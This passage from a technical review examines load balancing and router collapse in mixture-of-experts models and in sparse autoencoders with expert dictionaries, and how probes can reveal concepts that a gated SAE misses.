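| Same | Biases | 0.08 | 20.40 |
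| Same | K-Means router with biases | 0.04 | 21.01 |

Biases gave a far more even load in all three comparisons, and slightly better predictions. Wang and colleagues used α = 0.001 for the balancing loss, a tenth of the value Fedus and colleagues chose, so a stronger penalty would have narrowed the gap in load, though it would probably have raised perplexity. Biases add no gradient, but they still affect what the experts learn because they change which tokens each expert trains on.

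### What balance does to specialisation

Ahrac and colleagues trace the conflict between balance and prediction to the router vectors. The Switch loss uses the probabilities of all the experts, so every token changes every router vector along that token's activation, whichever experts process it. Activations don't average to zero, so the vectors accumulate a shared component. The researchers trained two models with 64 experts per layer from the same starting weights, on about 50 billion tokens each. The average cosine similarity between router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 in the model balanced with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 in the one balanced with biases.

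They conclude that the loss leaves the router with less information for telling experts apart. But a component that all the vectors share adds the same amount to every expert's score, which changes neither the ranking nor the softmax. Only the differences between the vectors affect routing, and cosine similarity does not measure the absolute size of those differences. The small gap in perplexity, 20.54 against 20.40, also suggests the practical damage was limited.

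The most direct claim that collapse persists in well-trained models comes from *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers*, which reports collapse in ten MoE models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, including GPT-OSS-120B and several Qwen3 models. The collapse increases with depth in OLMoE. The paper identifies collapse by the correlation between the router's vectors for different experts, so its results don't establish that the routers neglect any experts. Balancing losses may have caused some of the correlation, since OLMoE was trained with a Switch-style loss. They probably don't explain the trend with depth, because the router vectors in Ahrac and colleagues' model were no more similar in the last layer than in the first.

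The same paper does have evidence that routers leave useful knowledge unused. Its method adds a second set of routing scores, calculated from the experts' weights, without further training the model. With all experts available, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's average on eight benchmarks from 48.8 to 55.2. The experts could evidently contribute more than they did under the original routing, much as an SAE can contain a latent that its gate rarely turns on. But the researchers tuned the mixture of the two sets of scores on data from the tasks. The original model also scored only 29.0% on HellaSwag, a four-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, so the baseline may understate the model's ability.

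Stronger balancing can also harm the main task when its gradients oppose specialisation among the experts, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, tried to reduce this conflict by dividing the experts into groups. One loss term penalises concentration on a few groups, and another rewards decisive choices within each group. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 58 billion tokens, had 5.6% lower perplexity than OLMoE-7B and a 40% more even load. The trade-off therefore depends partly on how the designer imposes balance.

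### How evenly trained routers use their experts

*Three Phases of Expert Routing* (Mouzouni, 2026) followed OLMoE through 20 checkpoints. Normalized routing entropy, which is 1 when all experts have equal loads, rose from 0.923 at the first checkpoint to 0.980, then slipped to 0.974 late in training. With 64 experts, these values correspond to using about 46, 59 and 57 experts equally, so by this measure the router was already fairly balanced at the first checkpoint.

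Mouzouni also fitted a coefficient for how strongly the router avoids crowded experts. It rose from 14 to between 36 and 39, then fell to 8.5, which Mouzouni interprets as an early emphasis on balance and a later one on choosing the best expert. In a second model, OpenMoE-8B, the coefficient also rose and then fell, though the rise came only after 600 billion tokens. The coefficient is less reliable than the entropy, because the theory behind it predicts expert loads no better than an ordinary softmax. Each OLMoE measurement used at most 673 tokens, which is enough to detect severe collapse but far too few to study rare concepts.

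*How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro, 2026) reports more uneven loads in its models, which were trained on 10 billion tokens with a Switch-style loss at α = 0.01. In the 1-billion-parameter softmax model, which chose two of 27 experts per token, the loads were clearly uneven but far from collapse. An average expert received 3.7% of the assignments, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points (a coefficient of variation of 0.34).

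They also tested alternatives to softmax that can give an expert a probability of exactly zero for a token. The expert then receives no balancing gradient from that token, which might make neglect worse. With one alternative, sparsemax, the coefficient of variation was 0.41 in the larger model. In a 300-million-parameter version, the researchers restored the missing gradients by using softmax probabilities in the balancing loss, but the coefficient rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Missing gradients were evidently not the main cause of the unevenness.

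A router can still collapse severely when trained with a balancing loss. Pavlitska and colleagues put eight experts into ResNet-18, an image classifier, and trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With the Switch loss, the router still sent most images to very few experts. A loss based on the entropy of the average expert weights spread the images more evenly, especially in adversarial training, which includes images altered to cause mistakes.

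In ordinary training, the collapse did little visible harm to accuracy. With the Switch loss, at least one expert classified the whole test set as well as the complete network did. Kiselev's experiment on handwritten digits helps explain this. It used two experts deliberately made too small to handle the task alone, and uneven routing lowered accuracy. If the experts were wide enough, one could handle the task alone, and collapse would hardly affect accuracy. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the router uses all its experts.

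Routers did not collapse in a small student project, *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (Rokah, Veress and colleagues, 2026), which used balancing penalties to train classifiers with eight experts on CIFAR-10. The version that chose two experts per image also had noise added to the router's scores. All eight experts stayed in use, and most specialised in one or two classes. However, CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 6,000 images each, so dividing the work by class also produces fairly even loads, whereas the concepts in ordinary text differ enormously in frequency.

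### Why an even load can still hide a concept

A concept that appears in one token out of 10,000 can change the fraction of tokens that an expert receives by at most 0.0001. If a balanced router over four expert dictionaries sends every token with this concept to the wrong one, one load rises from 0.25 to 0.2501 and another falls to 0.2499. If the average probabilities change by the same amounts, the Switch loss rises from 1 to 1.00000008 before it is multiplied by α. No balancing loss could usefully correct an error this small, and the loss doesn't identify the right expert.

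Adjustable biases have the same limitation, because they depend only on how many tokens each expert receives. In Ahrac and colleagues' models, each token goes to six of 64 experts, so an average expert processes 9.4% of tokens. Sending it every example of the concept, or none, would change its load by about 0.1% of that amount. Even their most balanced router had an expert overloaded by 3.7%.

That router also did worst on rare words. On the rarest 10% of the tokens to be predicted, the K-Means router's average loss was 0.061 higher than that of the learned router with biases, which means that the model gave the correct token about 6% less probability. The gap vanished on the most frequent tokens. Ahrac and colleagues had expected this, because a running average represents typical inputs better than unusual ones. The K-Means router's more even load did not protect rare concepts, but the two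 routers differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show that balance itself harms them.

Balancing can even reduce the dictionary space available to rare concepts. In the Switch example, the loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 might come from a router that perfectly separates four languages, with English making up 70% of the text and three rarer languages 10% each. Each rarer language would then have a whole expert dictionary. Requiring exactly 25% per expert would spread English across at least three experts, and the other languages would have to share one dictionary and a small part of another.

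A router that assigned tokens at random would have an almost even load, but it would split every concept among all the experts. In a training set of 100 million tokens, a concept that occurs once in every 10,000 tokens appears 10,000 times. With 16 expert dictionaries, each would train on about 625 of those examples. A fully collapsed router would send all 10,000 to one dictionary, but that dictionary would have to represent every concept in the data with a sixteenth of the SAE's latents. An auditor can't tell from load alone which router would lead to better detection of the concept.

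### How far the comparison with SAEs holds

The comparison works best for SAEs with expert dictionaries. Their routers and dictionaries train together, so a dictionary with an early lead can improve faster and attract more activations. Geometric coupling should also occur, because the gradients for the router vector and for the encoder row of an active latent are both multiples of the activation, apart from any learned offsets. Inactive latents in the selected dictionary don't contribute to the coupling, so it may be weaker than in a language model. The Switch SAE already includes a balancing term, which should reduce the risk of load collapse but has the same limitation for rare concepts.

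Routers that choose among layers differ more. An expert adapts to the inputs it receives and may be of little use on others. When Brogueira and colleagues ran eight experts per token in a softmax model trained with two, its loss rose by 0.58, partly because the additional experts received much of the weight. But a layer's activations come from a language model that is already trained, so they stay the same whether or not the SAE reads them. RouteSAE's single dictionary can still sustain the loop by getting better at reconstructing the layer it reads most, but the layers it rarely reads keep all their information, and a new SAE could learn from them.

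RouteSAE also lacks the geometric coupling that Ahrac and colleagues describe. Its router takes the sum of nine layers' activations as input, while its dictionary takes only the selected layer's, so their updates point in different directions.

RouteSAE has no balancing term. Adding the Switch loss might spread its router's choices across layers, but the value of the loss would not reliably show whether the router had collapsed. Zeng and colleagues found that layer 3 received 99.4% of the choices. With that share, if the average probabilities were nearly flat (0.12 for layer 3 and 0.11 for each other layer), the loss before the factor α would be only 1.08. If the router were nearly certain of its choices, the same loads would give a value close to 9. Counting the selected layers directly would reveal the collapse in both cases.

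Reading all the layers equally often is not a sensible goal either, because nothing guarantees that each of the nine layers is best for a ninth of the tokens. In a mixture-of-experts language model, using the experts more evenly can give rarely used ones the training they need. Forcing RouteSAE to read a layer more often may train its dictionary more on that layer, but it may also make the SAE miss concepts that were readable in other layers.

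MoE models can also compensate for a poor routing choice in ways that SAEs usually can't. In the Switch Transformer, tokens that exceed an expert's capacity skip the expert and continue unchanged through the residual stream. Ahrac and colleagues' models include two shared experts that process every token.

The two kinds of network also have different purposes. A language model's users may not care whether it relies on one expert or uses eight evenly, as long as it predicts text equally well. An SAE's users want to know which concepts are present, so collapse that is harmless in Pavlitska and colleagues' image classifier could be a serious fault in an SAE. Uneven load, however, slows down large language models whose experts run on separate processors, and is a much smaller problem for an SAE that fits on a single processor.

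NR-SAE's frozen router cannot collapse during SAE training, but an uneven load can still leave some dictionaries with too little data. Over ten million training tokens, the average dictionary received 625,000 examples. If Gemma used one expert a tenth as often as average, that expert's dictionary would receive 62,500. More training text would help that dictionary, but rebalancing the router would break the match between dictionaries and experts.

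Training length is another reason for caution. Mouzouni's first OLMoE checkpoint comes after roughly 21 billion tokens, about 200 times as many as RouteSAE trains on in total. The numbers of updates differ less, because language models use much larger batches. But measurements that start this late can't show how a router behaves in its first few hundred steps, when Eigen and colleagues saw some experts gain a lasting lead. An SAE designer would need to record the router's choices from the start of training to catch such a lead before it becomes permanent.

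## Whether separate experts specialise or learn the same features

Even with a perfectly balanced router, a Switch SAE has to store some concepts in more than one expert or miss them on some tokens, because most tokens carry several concepts and the SAE uses only one expert per token. Suppose only expert 3 has a latent for legal language and only expert 9 has one for Basque. On a token from a Basque court ruling, the SAE will miss the Basque if it uses expert 3 and the legal language if it uses expert 9. Moving the Basque latent to expert 3 would fix this case, but the SAE would then miss the Basque in recipes and football reports that go to other experts.

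Mudide and colleagues point out that no grouping of features avoids this duplication, since features from different groups will sometimes occur together. The copies use up latents. If 100 concepts, such as plural nouns and the past tense, occur in every kind of text, an SAE with 16 experts needs 1,600 latents to represent them in every expert, while a TopK SAE needs 100. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, the 1,500 extra copies take up about 6%.

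### What the Switch SAE gains and loses

For each activation x, the Switch SAE computes:

p = softmax(W(x − c))

s = the expert with the largest pᵢ

x̂ = pₛ·Dₛ·TopK(Eₛ(x − b)) + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α·d·(load-balancing loss)

Each expert has its own encoder Eₛ and decoder Dₛ, c and b are learned offsets, and d is the number of dimensions in x. The balancing term comes from the Switch Transformer. As in RouteSAE, multiplying by pₛ gives the router a gradient. RouteSAE also scales the target, so a lower probability reduces its loss. But the Switch SAE's target is the full activation, so lowering pₛ only makes the reconstruction too weak, and training does not push the probabilities down.

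Mudide and colleagues trained their Switch SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 820 million tokens of web text, and compared them with TopK SAEs. In the comparison at equal compute, each expert had 24,576 latents, as many as the entire TopK SAE, so a Switch SAE with eight experts had 196,608 in total. These Switch SAEs reconstructed activations better than the TopK SAE. In a separate series with k = 32, Switch SAEs often matched a TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the training compute.

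Switch SAEs with 24,576 latents divided among 16 to 128 experts consistently did somewhat worse than the TopK SAE of the same width, though they needed up to 128 times less computation per activation. The performance gap narrowed as the total number of latents grew.

The drop in performance at equal width also depends on which activations the SAE reconstructs. The table compares SAEs with k = 64, and each Switch SAE has eight experts. Setting the activations to zero damages the language model's predictions, and loss recovered is the share of that damage that the SAE's reconstruction undoes.

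| Activations | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| GPT-2 layer 2, MLP output | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.701 |
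| Gemma-2-2B layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

Routing hurt performance only slightly on the residual stream, but much more on attention and MLP outputs. The layer 2 MLP is the most worrying case, because the two SAEs explained almost the same variance but the Switch SAE recovered far less of the loss. The Switch SAE missed a part of the activation that was tiny in size but mattered for GPT-2's predictions.

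The balancing weight α mattered less than it does in language models. Mudide and colleagues tried eleven values from 0.001 to 100, with 16 and 32 experts. Reconstruction error changed little, and α = 3 was best for both. If weak balancing had let the router collapse onto one of 16 experts, the SAE would have had only 1,536 usable latents, and its error should have risen sharply. Complete collapse therefore seems unlikely in these runs, though a milder imbalance might not have affected the error.

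### Counting the copies

Mudide and colleagues counted a latent as a near-duplicate if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with its closest neighbour. The TopK SAEs had essentially none, while 5% to 10% of latents were near-duplicates in Switch SAEs of the same width. The share rose with the number of experts and fell at larger k.

That percentage overstates the waste in one respect, because it counts the copy worth keeping. If all the duplicates came in pairs, removing the redundancy would free only half of them. But the percentage also excludes copies with a similarity below 0.9, and the average similarity between nearest neighbours rose as well.

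The experts specialised to some extent. In a Switch SAE with 16 experts and k = 64, the researchers matched each latent in one expert with its closest neighbour in another and averaged the similarities. Every pair of experts scored higher than blocks of latents drawn at random from a TopK SAE, which scored about 0.2. Expert 0 had little in common with most of the others, while experts 7 and 10 were very similar.

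The evidence about which features get duplicated is less direct. A language model read descriptions of 1,000 latents and judged whether each latent would fire in a given passage. It correctly identified more of the passages where the latent fired for Switch SAEs than for TopK SAEs of the same width, but it also gave more false positives. Mudide and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward duplicating frequent features, which are easier to detect and more prone to false positives.

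The gate could produce the same false alarms. Suppose expert 9 has a latent that fires on past-tense verbs, but only when the router sends them to expert 9. Its description would probably be "past-tense verbs", so the judge would predict that it fires on all of them, including those sent to other experts. These false alarms would still be evidence of copies in other experts, or of missed cases, but not specifically of a bias toward frequent concepts.

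### Scale SAE opens several experts

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, tried to remove the need for copies by opening more than one expert per token. Their Scale SAE divides 24,576 latents among 64, 128 or 256 experts and opens 2, 4 or 8 of them, respectively. It always scores 768 latents per token, the same number as a Switch SAE that opens one of 32 experts. The Switch SAE can choose from only 32 sets of latents, whereas opening 2 of 64 experts allows 2,016 combinations and opening 4 of 128 allows more than ten million. For a token from the Basque court ruling, the router can now open both the Basque and the legal-language experts. The constraint returns when a token's concepts are spread over more experts than the router opens.

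A single TopK step then selects the k highest-scoring latents across all the open experts. With k = 3, if one expert's highest scores are 9, 7 and 2 and another's are 5 and 1, the SAE keeps the latents that scored 9, 7 and 5. An expert with no relevant latents uses none of the k places.

The second change, feature scaling, acts on each expert's encoder:

new row = mean + (1 + ω)·(row − mean)

The mean is the average of the expert's encoder rows, and ω is learned. For example, the rows (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.92 and a mean of (1, 0). With ω = 1, they become (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.4), and their similarity falls to 0.72. ω was always positive after training, so it moved the rows apart. But an encoder without ω could learn the same rows, so ω affects how the SAE trains, not what it can represent. ω also can't separate two identical rows in the same expert, because it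 moves both by the same amount.

Xu and colleagues report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than existing SAEs with expert dictionaries. Redundancy is again the share of latents whose similarity to another latent exceeds 0.9. Feature scaling roughly halved that share at k = 16, so activating several experts presumably accounts for most of the 99% reduction.

Removing copies probably doesn't explain the whole fall in error. If at most 10% of latents were near-duplicates, as in the original Switch SAEs, removing them would free at most a tenth of the dictionary for other features, which is unlikely to cut the error by a quarter. The greater choice of combinations is a more plausible reason.

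The Switch SAE baseline also looks weak. Xu and colleagues found that a Switch SAE with 24,576 latents in 32 experts did no better than a TopK SAE with 768 latents, only one per dimension of the residual stream. Mudide and colleagues had trained a Switch SAE of the same size on the same layer for the same number of steps, and it did only slightly worse than a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the later Switch SAE trained badly. Xu and colleagues report unstable training whenever only one expert is active. The 24% may therefore overstate the gain over a well-trained Switch SAE.

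### The account of activation collapse

Feature scaling is meant to counter what Xu and colleagues call activation collapse, in which many different inputs activate the same few experts and latents. The decoder then receives too little information to distinguish the inputs, so error and redundancy both rise. Activation collapse is broader than router collapse because it also covers latents within an expert.

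The test used 13,500 verbs and measured the average share of active latents that two verbs have in common. With several experts open, feature scaling reduced this overlap by 6% on average, and by up to 31% in the sparsest setting. With only one expert open, the overlap was low without scaling, and scaling increased it. The paper attributes the low overlap in that case to redundancy, with similar verbs activating different copies of the same latent.

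That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the measure hard to interpret, because low overlap can come from distinct concepts or from scattered copies of the same feature. Two verbs should also share some latents, such as one for verbs in general, so less overlap is not always better.

In the paper's example, the word "apples" in a sentence about apples and oranges activated eight experts. Expert 0 supplied latents for plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits, so it mixed grammar with meaning. Expert 50 supplied two latents for Apple the company, which duplicate each other and are wrong here because the sentence is about fruit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy and imperfect specialisation remain.

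### The biomedical test

An evaluation on biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, is the closest either SAE paper comes to testing unusual concepts. The SAEs had trained on general web text. Scale SAE had the lowest reconstruction error in nearly all settings, while the Switch SAE deteriorated, especially at k = 32 and above. On loss recovered, Scale SAE and the 768-latent TopK SAE were close throughout, with Scale SAE slightly behind when k was 4 or less and ahead when k was 8 or more.

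This shows that Scale SAE's lower error extends to a specialised subject, but it is much weaker evidence about biomedical concepts. Exam questions consist largely of ordinary words, so an SAE could miss every disease name and still have a low average error. GPT-2 also may not represent many of the relevant concepts. A dictionary 32 times as large recovered only about as much loss as the small one.

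### Telling specialisation from collapse

Xu and colleagues also ran 1,500 past-tense verbs through their SAEs, ranked the experts by how often they opened, and plotted the cumulative share of activations. The curve was fairly flat when only one expert opened per token, so the verbs were spread over many experts. It was steep when several opened, because a few experts handled most of the activations. Xu and colleagues interpret the steep curve as specialisation.

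A collapsed router would produce the same steep curve, so the curve for past-tense verbs alone can't show whether the experts specialise. If three experts handled nearly all text, they would handle nearly all past-tense verbs too. The training loss includes a balancing term, which makes collapse less likely, but the paper describes activation collapse as a significant problem in SAEs of this type.

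The evidence lacks a comparison with how often the same experts open on all text. Suppose expert 5 opens on 60% of past-tense verbs. If it opens on 5% of all tokens, past-tense verbs are 12 times as likely as an average token to open it, which is strong specialisation. If it opens on 60% of all tokens, past-tense verbs are no more likely than an average token to open it.

Entropy extends the comparison to all experts at once. With four experts, entropy is 0 bits if one expert takes every token and 2 bits if all four take equal shares. Subtracting the average entropy within each kind of input from the entropy over all text gives the information that the kind of input carries about the choice of expert. For four equally common kinds of input:

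| Router | Entropy over all text | Average entropy within one kind | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everything to one expert | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assigns tokens evenly at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives each kind its own expert | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The curve for past-tense verbs corresponds to the third column, which is 0 for both the collapsed and the specialised router. A balancing loss corresponds to the second column, which can't distinguish specialisation from random assignment. Only the difference between the two columns identifies the specialised router. The kinds of input have to come from labels, because a router that always picks the highest score always makes the same choice for a given activation.

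*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes language models in which a "Standing Committee" of experts ranks among the most used in more than 80% of the subject areas tested. These experts would look like specialists if they were tested on only one subject, which is why the comparison across subjects matters.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives an example of real specialists in toy networks with ten experts. Experts that each represented two features cleanly ran on 9.6% of arbitrary inputs, 30% of inputs where their features were active along with others, and 96% of inputs where only their features were active. They were clearly specialised by the ratio test, but they still did not run on about 70% of the mixed inputs, which is the same problem as with the Basque court ruling.

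The flat curve for single-expert routing is better evidence about whether experts specialise than the steep ones. A router that opens one expert could send every past-tense verb to the same expert, but this one did not. It presumably sorted the verbs by something else, such as topic, so each expert needed its own latent for the past tense. The steepness of the other curves depends partly on how many experts open, since no expert can take more than half of the activations when two open, or a sixteenth when sixteen do. Xu and colleagues suggest that the flatter curve with sixteen open experts may help explain that version's weaker performance, but this limit made some flattening unavoidable.

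### What experts in language models specialise in

Models trained to predict text provide a larger body of evidence on how routers divide concepts. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) compare two hypotheses. An expert might specialise in one broad domain, such as medicine, or in many fine-grained features that are largely unrelated. Each expert has to take many fine-grained features because there are far more features than experts, so the hypotheses differ over whether those features are related.

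Two arguments suggest that a single expert may learn unrelated features. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert's parameters with little interference, just as sparse features can share dimensions. Load balancing could also have this effect, because when a training batch contains text from only a few domains, spreading it over all the experts forces each domain to use many of them. This argument seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches hold about 4 million tokens and so must cover many domains.

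To test the hypotheses, the researchers used ordinary SAEs to find the 20 latents that most strongly favoured each expert's selection. A language model described the latents, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered a single domain, its 20 latents should fall into one group, whereas random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. On average, each expert's latents fell into 11.3 groups in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE, so they were more closely related than randomly assigned latents but covered far more than a single domain. One expert, for example, responded to C preprocessor directives as well as to herbs and spices.

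A second check compared 16 sources of text, including scientific papers, legal documents and code. In GPT-OSS-20B, each source made up roughly the same share of most experts' tokens as it did of the data. If an expert had specialised in legal documents, their share of its tokens would have been many times larger than their share of the data.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, also reject the idea that experts specialise in broad domains, but they see more unity in each expert. They describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. The two groups disagree partly because they scored their descriptions differently. Both had a language model predict from a written description when an expert would be active. Herbst and colleagues tested their descriptions on the strongest examples, half of them positive, and most experts scored above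 0.8 on F1. Always answering "active" would score 0.67 on that test. Lasy and colleagues used 15% positive examples, where always answering "active" would score 0.26. Their descriptions scored 0.49 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for the rival method. An expert's strongest examples may well share one task even if the expert does many other things on ordinary text.

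Herbst and colleagues also found that single neurons inside experts often identify a labelled concept almost perfectly, much better than neurons in models without experts. However, they tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. A neuron could recognise every LaTeX bracket that reaches its expert while most LaTeX brackets go to other experts. High accuracy within one expert therefore doesn't rule out copies of the same feature in other experts, or missed occurrences of the concept.

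The findings transfer to SAEs only in part. GPT-OSS-20B runs four experts per token and OLMoE runs eight, so concepts that occur together can be stored in different experts and still both be available. The same applies to Scale SAE. A Switch SAE runs only one expert per token, so training should favour storing concepts that occur together in the same expert. This fits the t-SNE maps of latents from Mudide and colleagues, where encoder directions from the same expert tend to cluster. A Switch SAE would need many more copies of features if its router scattered related concepts across experts, as GPT-OSS-20B's does.

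NR-SAE inherits such a router, and Bistras and Johnson have not yet counted its duplicate features. The method in *RouterInterp* can't estimate the number, because it assigns each latent to at most one expert and so can't detect a concept that several experts share. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether balancing losses force experts to become redundant.

### Whether copies crowd out rare concepts

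Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, provide a way to work out which concepts would lose their latents. They treat training as the allocation of a fixed number of latents among features:

loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of latents allocated to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on those tokens. If every feature needs exactly one latent, the best allocation covers the most frequent features first, until the latents run out.

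The model wasn't designed for SAEs with routers, but it extends to them easily. Suppose a common concept is active on 10% of tokens, spread evenly over 16 experts. A latent for it in any one expert helps on 0.625% of tokens, while the first latent for a concept that appears on one token in 100,000 helps on at most 0.001%. If both reduce the error by the same amount when they fire, even the sixteenth copy of the common latent reduces total error at least 625 times as much as the only latent for the rare concept. Under this model, duplication displaces only the rarest concepts the dictionary could otherwise have held.

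Losing concepts to duplicate latents would hardly affect the usual metrics. If a tenth of a dictionary's 24,576 latents were surplus duplicates, it would miss the 2,458 rarest concepts it could have covered. If a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, those concepts account for only about 1% of the occurrences of all 24,576 concepts.

If a tenth of the latents in a Switch SAE with eight experts of 24,576 latents each were surplus copies, it would still have about 177,000 distinct latents. That is about seven times as many as the TopK SAE it would replace at equal compute. Duplication is therefore a reason to expect a Switch SAE to capture fewer rare concepts than a TopK SAE of equal width, but it is too small to cancel the gain in size at equal compute.

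Splitting a rare concept's examples among the experts may do more harm than having several experts learn the same common concept. Some experts might learn the rare concept while others don't, and the SAE would then detect it in some contexts and miss it in others.

Common concepts could also take up many latents without a router. Michaud and colleagues show that an SAE can keep lowering its loss by tiling a curved feature with ever more latents. In one simulation, a single common feature of this kind took most of the dictionary, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in real SAEs. In their toy experiments, the effect disappeared when the feature also varied in strength, as many real features probably do. If it occurs, routing could make it worse, because every expert that receives part of the curve would need latents for it.

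So crowding out is likely at equal width, but no one has observed it. Mudide and colleagues and Xu and colleagues compared errors, loss recovered, interpretability scores and the similarity of latents, but neither group directly measured coverage, and none of these measures can be used to identify a concept that the dictionary lacks. Duplication also complicates a direct test. If 16 copies of one concept each fire on a different sixteenth of its tokens, a test that uses the best single latent will find only about 6% of those tokens, even though the copies together fire on all of them.

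## How an auditor can detect concepts the gate missed

The usual scores for SAEs can't identify a missing concept, so an auditor needs evidence from outside the SAE. If people can name the concept, labelled examples provide that evidence. If they can't, the auditor has to look for traces of it in what the SAE fails to reconstruct, or test the SAE on data and models with planted concepts.

### Testing for a concept by name

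Suppose the concept is legal language. The auditor collects tokens from legal passages and from similar passages that aren't legal, then splits both sets in half. The auditor uses one half to train a linear probe at each layer and pick the SAE latents that best match the labels. The other half is for checking that the probe still works and counting how many legal tokens activate the chosen latents. The count has to use the SAE's final output, because TopK or the router can zero a latent even when it matches a token well.

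A list of related concepts makes gaps easier to see. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. The model's answers don't show whether the layer the SAE reads represents a borough on a particular token, but the probe can check this.

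Zhang, Lin and colleagues distinguish detecting a concept, which requires only that a latent fire on all the concept's examples, from separating it, which also requires that the latent stay off elsewhere. Counting only missed tokens would be too lenient, because a latent that fires on every token misses none. If a latent misses 100 of 1,000 legal tokens and fires on 50 of 1,000 others, its separation error is 150 tokens.

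The auditor also has to decide how many latents can be used to detect each concept. Different experts may hold copies of the same latent, or a more specific latent may have absorbed some of the concept's tokens. Using the best latent from each expert avoids counting a token as a miss when a copy fires on it, but false alarms add up. Sixteen latents that each fire wrongly on 0.1% of tokens can together fire wrongly on up to 1.6%. An SAE without a router should be allowed the same number of latents, or the comparison will favour the gated one.

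Breaking the count down by expert shows where the misses occur. An imaginary Switch SAE that detects 540 of 1,000 legal tokens might give these results:

| Expert the router chose | Legal tokens | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 3 | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| Expert 9 | 300 | 50 | 17% |
| All others | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Expert 3 evidently has a good latent for legal language, and most of the misses come from tokens that the router sent to other experts. But those tokens may be harder examples that expert 3 would have missed too. For a router over layers, the auditor would make the same table by layer and include the probe's score at each layer. If the probe works at layer 10 but not at layer 3, and the router selects layer 3, the SAE never received the information in a form that a linear encoder could use.

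### What a probe can establish

If a probe works on new text, a linear calculation on that layer's activations can pick out the concept's tokens, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also rely on something that accompanies the concept, such as the long sentences in legal text. If the probe was trained on court rulings, testing it on contracts and advertisements would expose some of these shortcuts.

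In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another check, which is to give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. A probe that learns the arbitrary labels almost as well as the real ones may simply be memorising words. To find out whether the model uses a concept, the auditor has to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes accordingly.

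A failed probe is ambiguous too. The auditor may have too few examples, or the concept's activations may be mixed with those of other concepts so that no flat boundary can separate them. The auditor should therefore record the concept as untested rather than absent.

Linear probes can also outperform SAEs that have no learned router. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested probes and these SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 features with known directions, which suit both methods. Probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The latents of the best SAE averaged about 0.88 on the features they matched best. A similar gap in a gated SAE may therefore have nothing to do with its gate.

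Existing benchmarks can help with that comparison, but some of their scores are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests. The most reliable was a probing test with 113 datasets, which trains a classifier on a few of the SAE's latents. When the test used one latent per concept, results for the same SAE varied so little between runs that an accuracy difference of 0.004 exceeded the noise. An older version with five datasets needed a difference of 0.035.

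Those thresholds account only for noise in the test. When Chanin trained four similar SAE designs with three seeds each, a different design scored best on the older test for each seed. Comparing one gated SAE with one SAE without a router would therefore provide weak evidence, however many labelled examples the auditor had.

Two other SAEBench measures, which remove latents and record the effect on a probe, did worse. On artificial data, one of them gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Scores on both measures could also fall as training continued.

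Even the better probing test can miss gaps if it uses too many latents. With 16 latents per concept, nearly every SAE in the artificial test exceeded 99% accuracy on single features that its dictionary was expected to cover. Yet the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier can evidently combine imperfect latents into a good detector, but an auditor reading latents one at a time could still overlook the concept. Chanin also cites research in which dictionaries of random features matched trained SAEs on probing, so a coverage test should include a random dictionary for comparison.

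### Separating the gate from the dictionary

If a gated SAE detects a concept in fewer tokens than an SAE without a gate, the auditor can force the gate open and count again. Suppose the concept occurs in 1,000 tokens. The SAE without a gate detects it in 900, the gated SAE in 540, and the gated SAE with its gate forced open in 860. Opening the gate recovers 320 of the 360 lost detections. The other 40 are lost because the gated SAE's dictionary represents the concept less well.

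The table adds two imaginary concepts with the same result for the gated SAE but different causes.

| Concept | No router | Gated | Forced open | Lost to the shut gate | Lost to the dictionary |
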